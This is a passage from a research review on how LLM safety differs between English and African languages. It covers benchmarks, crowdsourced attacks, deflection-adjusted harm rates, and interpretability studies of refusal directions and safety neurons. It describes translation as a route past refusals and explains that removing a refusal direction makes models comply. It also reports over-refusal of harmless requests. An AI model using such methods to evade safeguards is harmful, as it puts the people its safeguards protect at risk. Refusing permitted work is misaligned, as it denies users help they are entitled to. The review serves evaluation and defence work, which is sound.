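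The disagreements may not cancel out, because native speakers labelled a larger share of answers as harmful than GPT-4.1 did for all five models. They labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled 9.3% as harmful across the three sets and 12.9% in the set where GPT-5.2 did worst. For GPT-4o, the native speakers' figure was 47.0% and GPT-4.1's was 23.5%. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, or the native speakers may have set a lower bar for harm, but it is also quite possible that GPT-4.1 overlooks harmful answers in these languages. Nobody graded the English answers in this way, so the true gap between English and the African languages could be larger or smaller than the main table suggests.

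An October 2026 study by Anyanwu and colleagues used 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, 172 from existing collections and 228 new. The requests are split equally among four categories: hateful or abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 answers, about 120 for each model in each language, and another person settled their disagreements. The two scorers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.64 on every measure.

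| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% | 87% |

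Attack success rates rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba, although the paper's summary says they rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. Three of the four models with lower rates in Yoruba understood fewer than a third of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the question, and Aya 101, a model that Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, sometimes repeated a greeting.

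The two increases in Yoruba are more worrying. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the requests in English but 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled. Llama 3.3 70B understood only 31% of the Yoruba requests, yet it gave harmful answers to just as many. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and still gave few harmful answers, so such increases aren't inevitable.

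The comprehension scores aren't fully reliable, however. The graders judged that GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English, which can't be right. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the graders probably counted most of those refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% of the English requests but was graded as understanding 98%.

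Stereotypes account for most of the increase in harmful answers from English to Pidgin. Across the six models, harmful answers in this category rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. Under the grading rules, overly positive generalisations about a group also counted as harmful. Requests for harmful instructions succeeded 27% of the time in both languages, and the rates for political manipulation and hateful language differed by five points or less.

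All six models are small or fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about current flagships. However, small open models may remain in use long after their developers have replaced them.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues also compared prejudice across languages, using much newer models. They wrote 4,900 sentence openings about social groups, such as what people would think if a member of the group were successful, and translated them into Kiswahili with Google Translate. Native speakers checked the translations and some of the answers but didn't write the sentences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every sentence in both languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each result contained a stereotype.

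Overall, the models stereotyped about as often in Kiswahili as in English. GPT-5.2 did so in 43.4% of its English answers and 44.8% of its Kiswahili ones, and Gemini in about 38% of both. But GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 sentences in English and none in Kiswahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.

Zhang and colleagues call these refusals false alarms because the sentences were neutral, and they suggest that English words for certain groups trigger them. If they are false alarms, GPT-5.2 behaved better in Kiswahili on these sentences. But a model may be right to refuse to finish a sentence about what a whole ethnic group "tends to" do, in which case Kiswahili speakers lost some protection. Either way, GPT-5.2 can refuse in Kiswahili, since it refused all 100 of the harmful requests translated into that language in *TukaBench*.

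The refusals may also explain most of the one large difference in stereotyping. GPT-5.2's stereotyping rate for sentences about race and ethnicity was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Kiswahili, and 104 of the 169 refusals were for these sentences. The published statistics imply about 600 such sentences per language. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, about 235 of the 496 sentences (47%) that GPT-5.2 completed in English contained one, which would shrink the gap from 12 percentage points to about 4.

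TukaBench's harmless set tests over-refusal more broadly, with requests that resemble harmful ones but are safe to answer. The figures below are averages over the eight models with published results.

| Response to harmless requests | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 40% | 33% |
| Refused | 48% | 40% |
| Deflected | 13% | 28% |

*The figures are rounded, so a column may not add up to exactly 100%.*

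The models refused harmless requests less often in African languages than in English, but they also helped less often, because deflections (answers that missed the point) more than doubled. In Yoruba, the models deflected 38% of harmless requests and refused 33%.

### A crowdsourced benchmark without scores

The largest collection of African-language attacks comes from a public competition. The mobile operators' trade association GSMA and the data-science competition platform Zindi launched it in March 2026 (GSMA, 2026). Participants tried to make models on an approved list misbehave in African languages. According to Zindi (2026), 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks.

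GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes how the organisers kept about a tenth of the attacks. They removed near-duplicates, had several LLM judges score the rest (partly for how specific they were to a culture), and kept only attacks that worked repeatedly. The resulting 4,216 tests appeared on 29 July 2026. Kiswahili accounts for 33.4% of them, followed by Hausa (21.6%), Yoruba (14.1%), Igbo (9.3%), isiZulu (6.4%), Afrikaans (3.7%), Amharic (3.3%) and Akan, a language of Ghana (3.2%). GSMA doesn't itemise the remaining 5%. Harmful instructions and illegal activity are the most common risks, and unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7%.

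The published material contains no scores for any model, as tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out. The number of tests says nothing about how often models fail, since the organisers deliberately discarded attacks that didn't work. The use of LLM judges is another weakness, given how often GPT-4.1 disagreed with native speakers about answers in Igbo and Amharic. (Two other African collections, *UbuntuGuard* (2026) and *AfriGuard* (2026), are more relevant to filters and further training.)

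Developers could still use the tests to compare new models with one another. Zindi required an English version of every attack, so a tester with both versions could also compare results across languages, but that comparison would be harder to interpret. The organisers selected attacks that had already worked in their original form, usually in an African language. Some would fail in English only because they had not been selected for working in English, which would make models look less safe in African languages than they are.

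## Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

The attack success rate counts a deflection as safe, even though the model has not refused the request. *The Language Barrier* (2024) was an early attempt to separate safety from comprehension, measuring both how often GPT-4's answers were harmful and how often they were relevant. About 80% were relevant in low-resource languages, and nearly all were in high-resource ones. Speech models have the same problem. In *RedVox* (2026), GPT-realtime-2 was the safest speech model overall, but 9.9% of its responses were "safe by accident" because it had misunderstood the request.

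How researchers treat answers that show a failure to understand can decide which models and languages look safe. But some models seem to be least safe in English, and misunderstanding accounts for little of that.

### Leaving out the deflections

GPT-3.5's results in *TukaBench* show how much a single rate can hide. Its harmful answers barely changed between English (39.9%) and the African languages (38.1%), which looks like equal safety. But its refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8%, while deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. If we count only the requests that it either refused or answered harmfully, the harmful share is:

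English: 39.9 / (39.9 + 56.3) = 41.5%

African languages: 38.1 / (38.1 + 17.8) = 68.2%

The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 6.0% in English and 10.1% in the African languages. The table adds five other models.

| Model | All answers, English | All answers, African | Without deflections, English | Without deflections, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 41.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
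| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Grok-3 | 32.8% | 31.5% | 35.6% | 40.8% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 24.3% | 10.3% |

Across all 16 models, the average gap between English and the African languages grows from 1.4 percentage points to about 5. The number of models with a higher harmful share in African languages rises from 10 to 12.

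This calculation assumes that a model would have treated the deflected requests like the others if it had understood them. We can't check that directly, but we can calculate the extremes. GPT-3.5's harmful rate in African languages would stay at 38.1% if it would have refused every request it deflected, and rise to 82.2% if it would have helped with all of them. The English range, 39.9% to 43.7%, falls within this one, so GPT-3.5 could in principle have been equally safe in English and in African languages.

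For GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-3.2, the African range lies entirely above the English one, so the gap remains whatever we assume about deflections. GPT-5.2 is borderline, since its lowest possible rate in African languages equals its highest possible rate in English (9.3%). Grok-4 and Gemma 3 27B are safer in African languages even if they would have helped with every request they deflected. For the other eight models, the result depends on how many of the deflected requests they would have helped with. These comparisons assume that GPT-4.1's labels are correct, which is a generous assumption in Igbo or Amharic.

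One comparison suggests that leaving deflections out of the calculation is reasonable. On the Nigerian-written requests in Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% and the newer Grok-4.3 only 27.4%, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The newer model therefore looks less safe by attack success rate. But as a share of the responses that were not deflections, harmful answers were almost equal, at 26.3% for Grok-3 and 25.3% for Grok-4.3. We would expect this if Grok-4.3 understood more requests and helped with about the same share of them. However, this is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways.

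Many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's deflections in English were probably evasive or incomplete answers rather than misunderstandings, and leaving them out makes the model look worse than it is.

The treatment of deflections matters even more when we compare African languages with one another. These are the labels that native speakers gave to answers from five models:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Deflected | Harmful, without deflections |
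|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 58.7% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45.1% |
| Kiswahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56.2% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53.3% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 52.7% |

Amharic has the lowest attack success rate but the highest harmful share once deflections are excluded. Kiswahili moves from third lowest to lowest. The differences between Amharic, Yoruba, Chichewa and Hausa in the last column are too small to mean much. The Amharic figure is based on only 92 answers, which may include some of the 36 answers on which all three annotators disagreed.

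*TukaBench* recommends considering harmful answers and deflections together. Their combined share is 84.8% in Amharic and 38.4% in Kiswahili. This reasonably measures how often a harmful request fails to get a clear refusal, but it counts a garbled reply the same as usable instructions. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that a lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean a model's safeguards have been bypassed. Publishing the shares of harmful answers, deflections and refusals separately avoids the problem.

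A model can also understand a request and be unable to carry it out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages, including Kiswahili and Yoruba. The requests for song lyrics turned out to measure ability, because the model could reproduce lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no harmful answers in English, eight in Kiswahili, and between five and eight in each of the remaining languages. Including the lyrics requests would have made English look less safe because of the model's greater ability in English, which has little to do with safety.

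Anyanwu and colleagues used different requests and found the opposite order between English and Yoruba for the same model, which understood few of the Yoruba requests. The direction of the gap can evidently depend on the requests and the grading as well as on the model.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory, a statistical method that comes from school exams. (This is Max Zhang of Stanford University, not the Zhang of the Kiswahili stereotype study.) The method uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one.

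The researchers used the 315 MultiJail requests in all ten languages. They ran 16 models at up to four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations, and repeated every request ten times. That comes to about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 acted as the judge. The formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. The first bracket describes the model and the second describes how hard the request is to handle safely. The table gives the meaning of each term, with invented values for one model and one request.

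| Term | Meaning | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the request is in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests for all models | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
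| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |

In English, the sum is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In Kiswahili, the sum is 2 × (1.3 − 1.3) = 0, and the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. An attack success rate would show only that harmful answers had risen from 12% to 50%, while the formula also separates the causes. If τ were 0, the model would answer safely in Kiswahili 73% of the time, so more than half of the drop in safe answers is specific to this request in Kiswahili, perhaps because of a bad translation. The rest comes from the language in general and from this model's weakness in it.

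Adding 0.1 to γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. To settle the values, the researchers chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and kept their τ close to 0. In simulations, this method worked well when some requests became harder in other languages and others became easier, but it failed when half became harder and none became easier. The real data seem to lie in between, with a 59/41 split, but that split comes from estimates that used the same 40 requests.

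The results for τ give some support to the idea that low-resource languages cause particular problems. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 34% of the requests outside that group of 40 were harder to handle safely in Kiswahili than in English. The figure was 44% in Javanese and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the highest τ tended to concern physical harms such as theft and weapons.

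Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, which is hard to reconcile with Marx and Dunaiski's view that it is the critical factor. Bad translations did cause some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable or serious errors in 11% of the translations they checked, although MultiJail's translators were native speakers too. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming a car up. The Kiswahili version of the same question has the highest τ in the study, but no Kiswahili speaker rated the translations, so we don't know whether it has a similar error.

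### Models that were least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that English was the least safe language for 22 of their 61 configurations (all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five), although most earlier work suggests it should be the safest. GPT models fitted the earlier work better and often did worst in Kiswahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations cover only 16 models, because some models were tested in more than one setting. When the researchers used a single setting for each model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16. In some of these cases, the difference between languages is small. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its rate can't have varied much between languages.

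Grok's gap is much larger. Its configurations gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 14.7% in Kiswahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the configurations that answer without reasoning first, which gave harmful answers to 35.4% of English requests.

Detected misunderstandings explain little of why Grok's harmful rate is lower in Kiswahili than in English. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for signs that it had failed to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of answers across Kiswahili, Javanese and Bengali, and 1.8% in Kiswahili alone. Leaving out the flagged answers raises Grok's harmful rate in Kiswahili from 14.7% to 15.0%, still more than seven points below English.

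The check probably missed some misunderstandings, because any engagement with the content counted as genuine under its instructions. For example, an answer would pass if Grok misread a question and answered a slightly different, harmless one. But about a third of the Kiswahili answers would have to be misunderstandings to explain the whole gap with English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the result in Kiswahili.

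Incomprehension could explain more in other African languages. Kiswahili is the only sub-Saharan language in the study and the one that models handle best in *TukaBench*, where nine models deflected an average of 5% of translated requests in Kiswahili and 16% in Yoruba. A low rate of incomprehension in Kiswahili is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in Yoruba.

The grading is also uncertain. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-5.2 on all 30 of the Kiswahili answers they checked, but they read them through Google Translate. *TukaBench*'s results for Grok-4 suggest that native speakers may grade differently from an LLM judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the harmful share without deflections was 24.3% in English and 10.3% in African languages, which supports the English reversal. But when native speakers labelled answers to 50 requests, the share in African languages was 27.5%. Although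 the two samples aren't strictly comparable, the reversal is much less secure if it depends on an LLM judge.

A second set of requests in the Stanford study, XSafety, produced a similar count, with English least safe for 22 of 53 configurations. But eight GPT configurations joined this group and eight Grok configurations dropped out. English can therefore be a model's least safe language, but the results don't show that this is a fixed trait of Grok or that it can't happen with GPT models. XSafety doesn't cover Kiswahili, so its results don't bear on that language.

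Open models vary in the same way. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Llama was most vulnerable in English, while Olmo's attack success rate on one set of requests rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation. Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal. They doubt the cause is that requests work best in the language they were written in, partly because the pattern appeared in two collections that different groups had built in different ways.

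### Counting only requests that are safe in English

An October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages dealt with the English baseline differently. It counted only requests that a model had handled safely in English, and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer to the same request in another language:

bypass rate = (safe in English, harmful in the other language) / (safe in English)

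This excludes requests that the model would have helped with in English, so English testing would have missed every failure counted. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These rates are high, but poor translation accounts for part of them, because a judge who looks at the original English may count a helpful answer to a harmless mistranslation as a bypass.

A bypass rate also can't show that a model is safer in another language. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 22 of 100 requests in English and 15 in Kiswahili, and that ten requests succeed in both. Five requests succeed only in Kiswahili, so the bypass rate is 5 out of the 78 that fail in English, or 6.4%. The 12 that succeed only in English aren't counted. The bypass rate therefore suggests a weakness in Kiswahili, even though the model is safer in that language overall. The weakness is real because someone could exploit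 those five requests, but the rate doesn't compare the model's safety in the two languages.

Chance also adds to the bypass rate. If a model answers each request safely 80% of the time in any language, then it would fail in Kiswahili on 20% of the requests it happened to answer safely in English. It would fail on the same share if the tester asked again in English. A bypass rate is therefore much easier to interpret next to a second run in English. The problem may be worse in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that the same request more often got a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next.

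Nine of the ten models changed rank when the researchers changed the rule for which requests to count. If each model has its own list of requests that it handled safely in English, a cautious model keeps many difficult requests while a permissive model keeps mostly easy ones, so the two are tested on different requests. A common list, made up of requests that all the models handled safely, tests them on the same requests but removes the difficult ones that would tell them apart.

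*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that sells AI data services, describes a test with the same numbers of models and languages, and may draw on the same data. The company found smaller gaps in Indo-European and Austronesian languages than in other families. Most African languages belong to other families, though Afrikaans is Indo-European and Malagasy is Austronesian. Word order made no meaningful difference, and the company thinks the amount of available data is a more likely explanation. Because it used machine translation and an automated grader, the gaps it found may partly reflect how well those tools work in each language.

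### Which comparisons are safe to make

The best-supported comparison is between English and one other language, using the same model and requests, with harmful answers, refusals and deflections all reported. This comparison shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved less safely in the African languages in *TukaBench*, as far as the judge's labels can be trusted. Drawing the same conclusion about GPT-3.5 requires an assumption about its deflections.

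Comparing two models within one language is also fairly reliable. In the Stanford study, rankings by attack success rate and by estimated safety agreed closely within each language, but when the languages were pooled, 43% of the configurations moved ten or more places between the two rankings. Someone choosing a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers should look at results in Kiswahili rather than a multilingual average. They should also check that a model with a low attack success rate understood the prompts, because a model that doesn't understand them may appear to be the safest.

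Ranking languages is much riskier because the result depends on which models are sampled. English had the highest overall rate of harmful answers in the Stanford study, but this was due to Grok, which supplied 16 of the 61 configurations. A different mix of models could have put Kiswahili or Javanese at the top. The ranking of African languages by native speakers has the same weakness because it averages only five models.

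The estimates also don't carry over easily to a new family of models. Zhang and colleagues tested their formula by hiding part of the data and predicting which answers would be safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the formula scored 0.875 for a language left out of the data, far better than simpler methods. For a model family left out of the data, it scored 0.834, slightly worse than the 0.863 achieved by looking up how often other models had handled the same request safely in the same language. A regulator therefore couldn't use the formula to certify a new company's model in Kiswahili without testing that model.

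None of these methods shows whether a model refuses too many harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models on both harmful and harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the harmful requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen 2.5 7B refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, so it would appear to have no language gap if tested on those alone. But it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

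## Why English safety training may not carry over to African languages

A common explanation for the gap is that models learn abilities in pretraining that safety training doesn't cover. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) pointed out that pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does. A model may therefore use an ability from pretraining to help with a harmful request because it never learned to refuse a request of that kind. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation and gave translation into other languages as one of several examples. Developers had claimed that safety training carries over between languages, but the researchers advised caution about how far it does. They also argued that bigger models won't solve the problem, and may make it worse, unless developers extend safety training to match.

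### What this predicts

As a model's knowledge of a language improves, its harmful answers should first become more common and then less common. If it hardly knows the language, it should mostly deflect. If it knows the language partly, it may understand a request without connecting it to anything it learned to refuse, so harmful answers should be most common at this stage. If it knows the language well, it should understand harmful requests and mostly refuse them, either because its safety training included that language or because its English safety training carried over.

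The Yoruba results from Anyanwu and colleagues fit this pattern. Harmful answers were uncommon in the two models that understood almost none of the requests, more common in the two that understood nearly a third, and most common in GPT-4o mini, which understood most of them. They were rare again in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood nearly all. But only one model shows this final drop, the comprehension scores had problems, and the six models differ in many ways besides how well they understand Yoruba. The explanation also doesn't account for models such as Grok that were least safe in English.

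It also leaves open what goes wrong inside the model. A model may fail to detect that a Yoruba request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. Several research groups have studied models' internal states to find out.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes a request in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. After each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word. This list is its internal state at that point. To find the refusal direction, researchers give the model many harmful requests, record the internal state at one layer near the end of each request, and average the lists. They do the same with harmless requests and subtract the second average from the first:

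r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The direction r points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that refusal in English depends on this direction. Removing it from a model's internal states makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

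Researchers can calculate a second arrow from requests in another language. If it points the same way as the English one, the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests similarly in both languages.

### A weak English signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Twi (a form of Akan), Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output to produce literal translations, then rewrote these to suit local usage.

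The study's main measure, the retained component, is the percentage of the English arrow that survives in the other language (L):

retained component = (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN) × 100

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose the English arrow is (2, 0) and the other is (0.5, 1). The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1, the bottom is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and the retained component is 25%. A retained component of 100% would mean harmfulness shifts the internal state as far along the English arrow as it does in English. A negative value means it shifts the state the opposite way.

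For literal Kiswahili requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation is 4.7303 / 17.3232 = 0.273, or 27.3%. This was by far the highest of the 12 results:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

The other 11 are all under 10%, and six of them are negative. Llama's Kiswahili arrow pointed partly in the same direction as the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). The published figures also imply that the Kiswahili arrow was only 59% as long as the English one, and 0.46 × 0.59 gives the same 27%.

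The signal was usually weak even without the localised requests, and using them changed the scores by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models grasp the harmful meaning but fail to connect it to refusal. Their evidence that the models grasp the meaning is weak. They cite a Kiswahili answer from Mistral as fluent compliance that shows clear understanding, but according to the comment published beside it, Mistral failed to understand the literal request and had only limited understanding of the localised one. Native speakers also found corrupted Amharic script, constant repetition, and Twi questions that Qwen answered in French, and many of these failures look like misunderstandings.

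### Why the low scores are hard to interpret

The harmless English requests came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of parallel English and Twi texts, and the Hausa and Kiswahili ones from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. Each arrow therefore mixes harmfulness with every other difference between the sources, such as topic and length. These differences could make an African-language arrow point in a different direction from the English one even if the model registers harm equally well in both languages. The literal and localised arrows also look more alike than they otherwise would, because both start from the same harmless average.

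Another difficulty is the lack of a comparison language. Oppong and colleagues say that no moderately resourced language has good safety training in models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 9.1% of harmful requests in Polish and 3.5% in German. If German also had a retained component under 10%, we could infer little about safety from the low scores for African languages.

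The study's check on behaviour was inconclusive. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of several standard refusals. The average probability was about 1%. It was highest in Hausa (3.6%), where the retained component was close to zero in all three models, and only 0.2% in Kiswahili, where Llama's retained component was 27.3%. Models can also refuse using different wording, so these probabilities probably understate how often they refused.

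### Evidence for a shared direction

Wang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They machine-translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages, including only one from sub-Saharan Africa, Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one.

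The models generally behaved safely except in Yoruba. Before any changes, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B with 74.0% and Gemma 2 9B with 56.6%, while all three complied with under 10% in English. Removing the English direction still raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba to 87%, and adding it cut compliance to 28%. In most other languages, adding it reduced Gemma's compliance to zero.

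Wang and colleagues found that the directions separating harmful from harmless requests inside the models were roughly parallel across languages, but that the two kinds of request formed less distinct groups outside English. They think this blurring lets harmful requests through. That explanation doesn't fit Yoruba very well, since Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, where higher means better separation) but was still far less safe in Yoruba than in German.

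Their method may also have made the arrows look more alike. Before calculating each arrow, they discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Llama complied so often in Yoruba that the remaining requests may have been an unusual minority that already triggered its safety training. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so their arrows would also be based on requests that the models failed to recognise as harmful.

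Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 25%, 88% and 92% of harmful requests in these languages, compared with 5% in English and 62% in Yoruba. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore seems to carry over to other languages to varying degrees.

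Ivanova also argues that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. This claim is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The Bashkir direction had a much weaker effect.

Her results suggest that the African scores may depend on the choice of layer. The Bashkir direction had almost no similarity to the English one at layer 30, but much more at around layers 35 to 40. In Tajik, the similarity peaked at around layers 20 to 25. The retained components for the four African languages all come from layer 16, so they may not capture a stronger signal at other layers.

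### Shared neurons and features

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different group from both of the earlier Zhang studies, looked for smaller components that several languages share. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, they first identified each language's "safety neurons", small parts of a model that matter much more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones. They then kept the neurons that also appeared in English, which made up less than 0.3% of the total.

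Switching off the shared neurons raised Qwen3 8B's average attack success rate outside English from 22% to 34%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 23%. Languages in which the models were less safe also tended to share fewer neurons with English. Both results support the idea that the models' safety in other languages depends partly on their safety in English.

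The shared neurons are only part of the mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching them off raised the attack success rate by less than six percentage points. Switching off all the safety neurons found in each language raised it by an average of 36 points, although that average includes English. Afrikaans was the only African language in the study, and it is a poor stand-in for Hausa or Twi because it is closely related to Dutch.

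*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) broke models' internal states down into thousands of simpler features and checked which ones were associated with harmful answers. In Llama and Qwen, these safety features were closely entangled with the features that identify the request's language, especially in the last third of the layers, where the safety signals were strongest. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature were largely separate in those layers. English shared fewer safety features with the other languages than they shared with one another, which is surprising if English is the hub of a universal system. The amount of sharing evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

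### Whether the findings really conflict

The studies overlap in their models but hardly at all in their African languages.

| Study | Models | Sub-Saharan languages | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Several, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | Yoruba | Removed or added refusal directions |
| Oppong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Kiswahili | Compared directions with English |
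| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B | Afrikaans | Switched off safety neurons |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | None | Compared and altered features |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B | Yoruba, for reference | Removed or added refusal directions |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues changed the refusal direction themselves and observed the effect on the answers. Oppong and colleagues measured whether harmful requests in African languages activate that direction without intervention. Both findings can be true if the refusal mechanism works but some languages rarely trigger it, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to safety-aligned languages, and they class Yoruba as misaligned.

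The studies disagree about whether the arrows are parallel in languages where models seldom refuse. Wang and colleagues count Yoruba's arrow as roughly parallel to the English one, but Ivanova found that the two diverged in a larger Qwen model, and Oppong and colleagues found little similarity in 11 of their 12 cases. A fairer test would be to calculate arrows for Yoruba, Kiswahili and German in the same models, at every layer, using translations of the same harmful and harmless requests.

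### What probes of small models leave open

The three models in the African table have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and date from 2024. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may handle languages differently. Outside researchers can't run these probes on the flagship GPT, Claude or Gemini models because the companies don't release their internal numbers. GPT-5.2 refused all 100 translated Kiswahili requests in *TukaBench*, which shows that a low retained component in a small open model does not predict how a frontier model will answer.

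Internal measurements can also disagree. Oppong and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used a model's internal states to tell harmful from harmless English requests almost perfectly. When they applied it to harmful Kiswahili requests in Mistral, it often rated them as unsafe, even though Mistral's retained component in Kiswahili was −7.4%. The classifier may have detected a sign of harm that the arrow did not capture, or it may have reacted to something unrelated to harm. To find out, researchers would have to change the internal signal and check whether Mistral's answers also changed, which this study did not do.

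## Safety filters and further training for African languages

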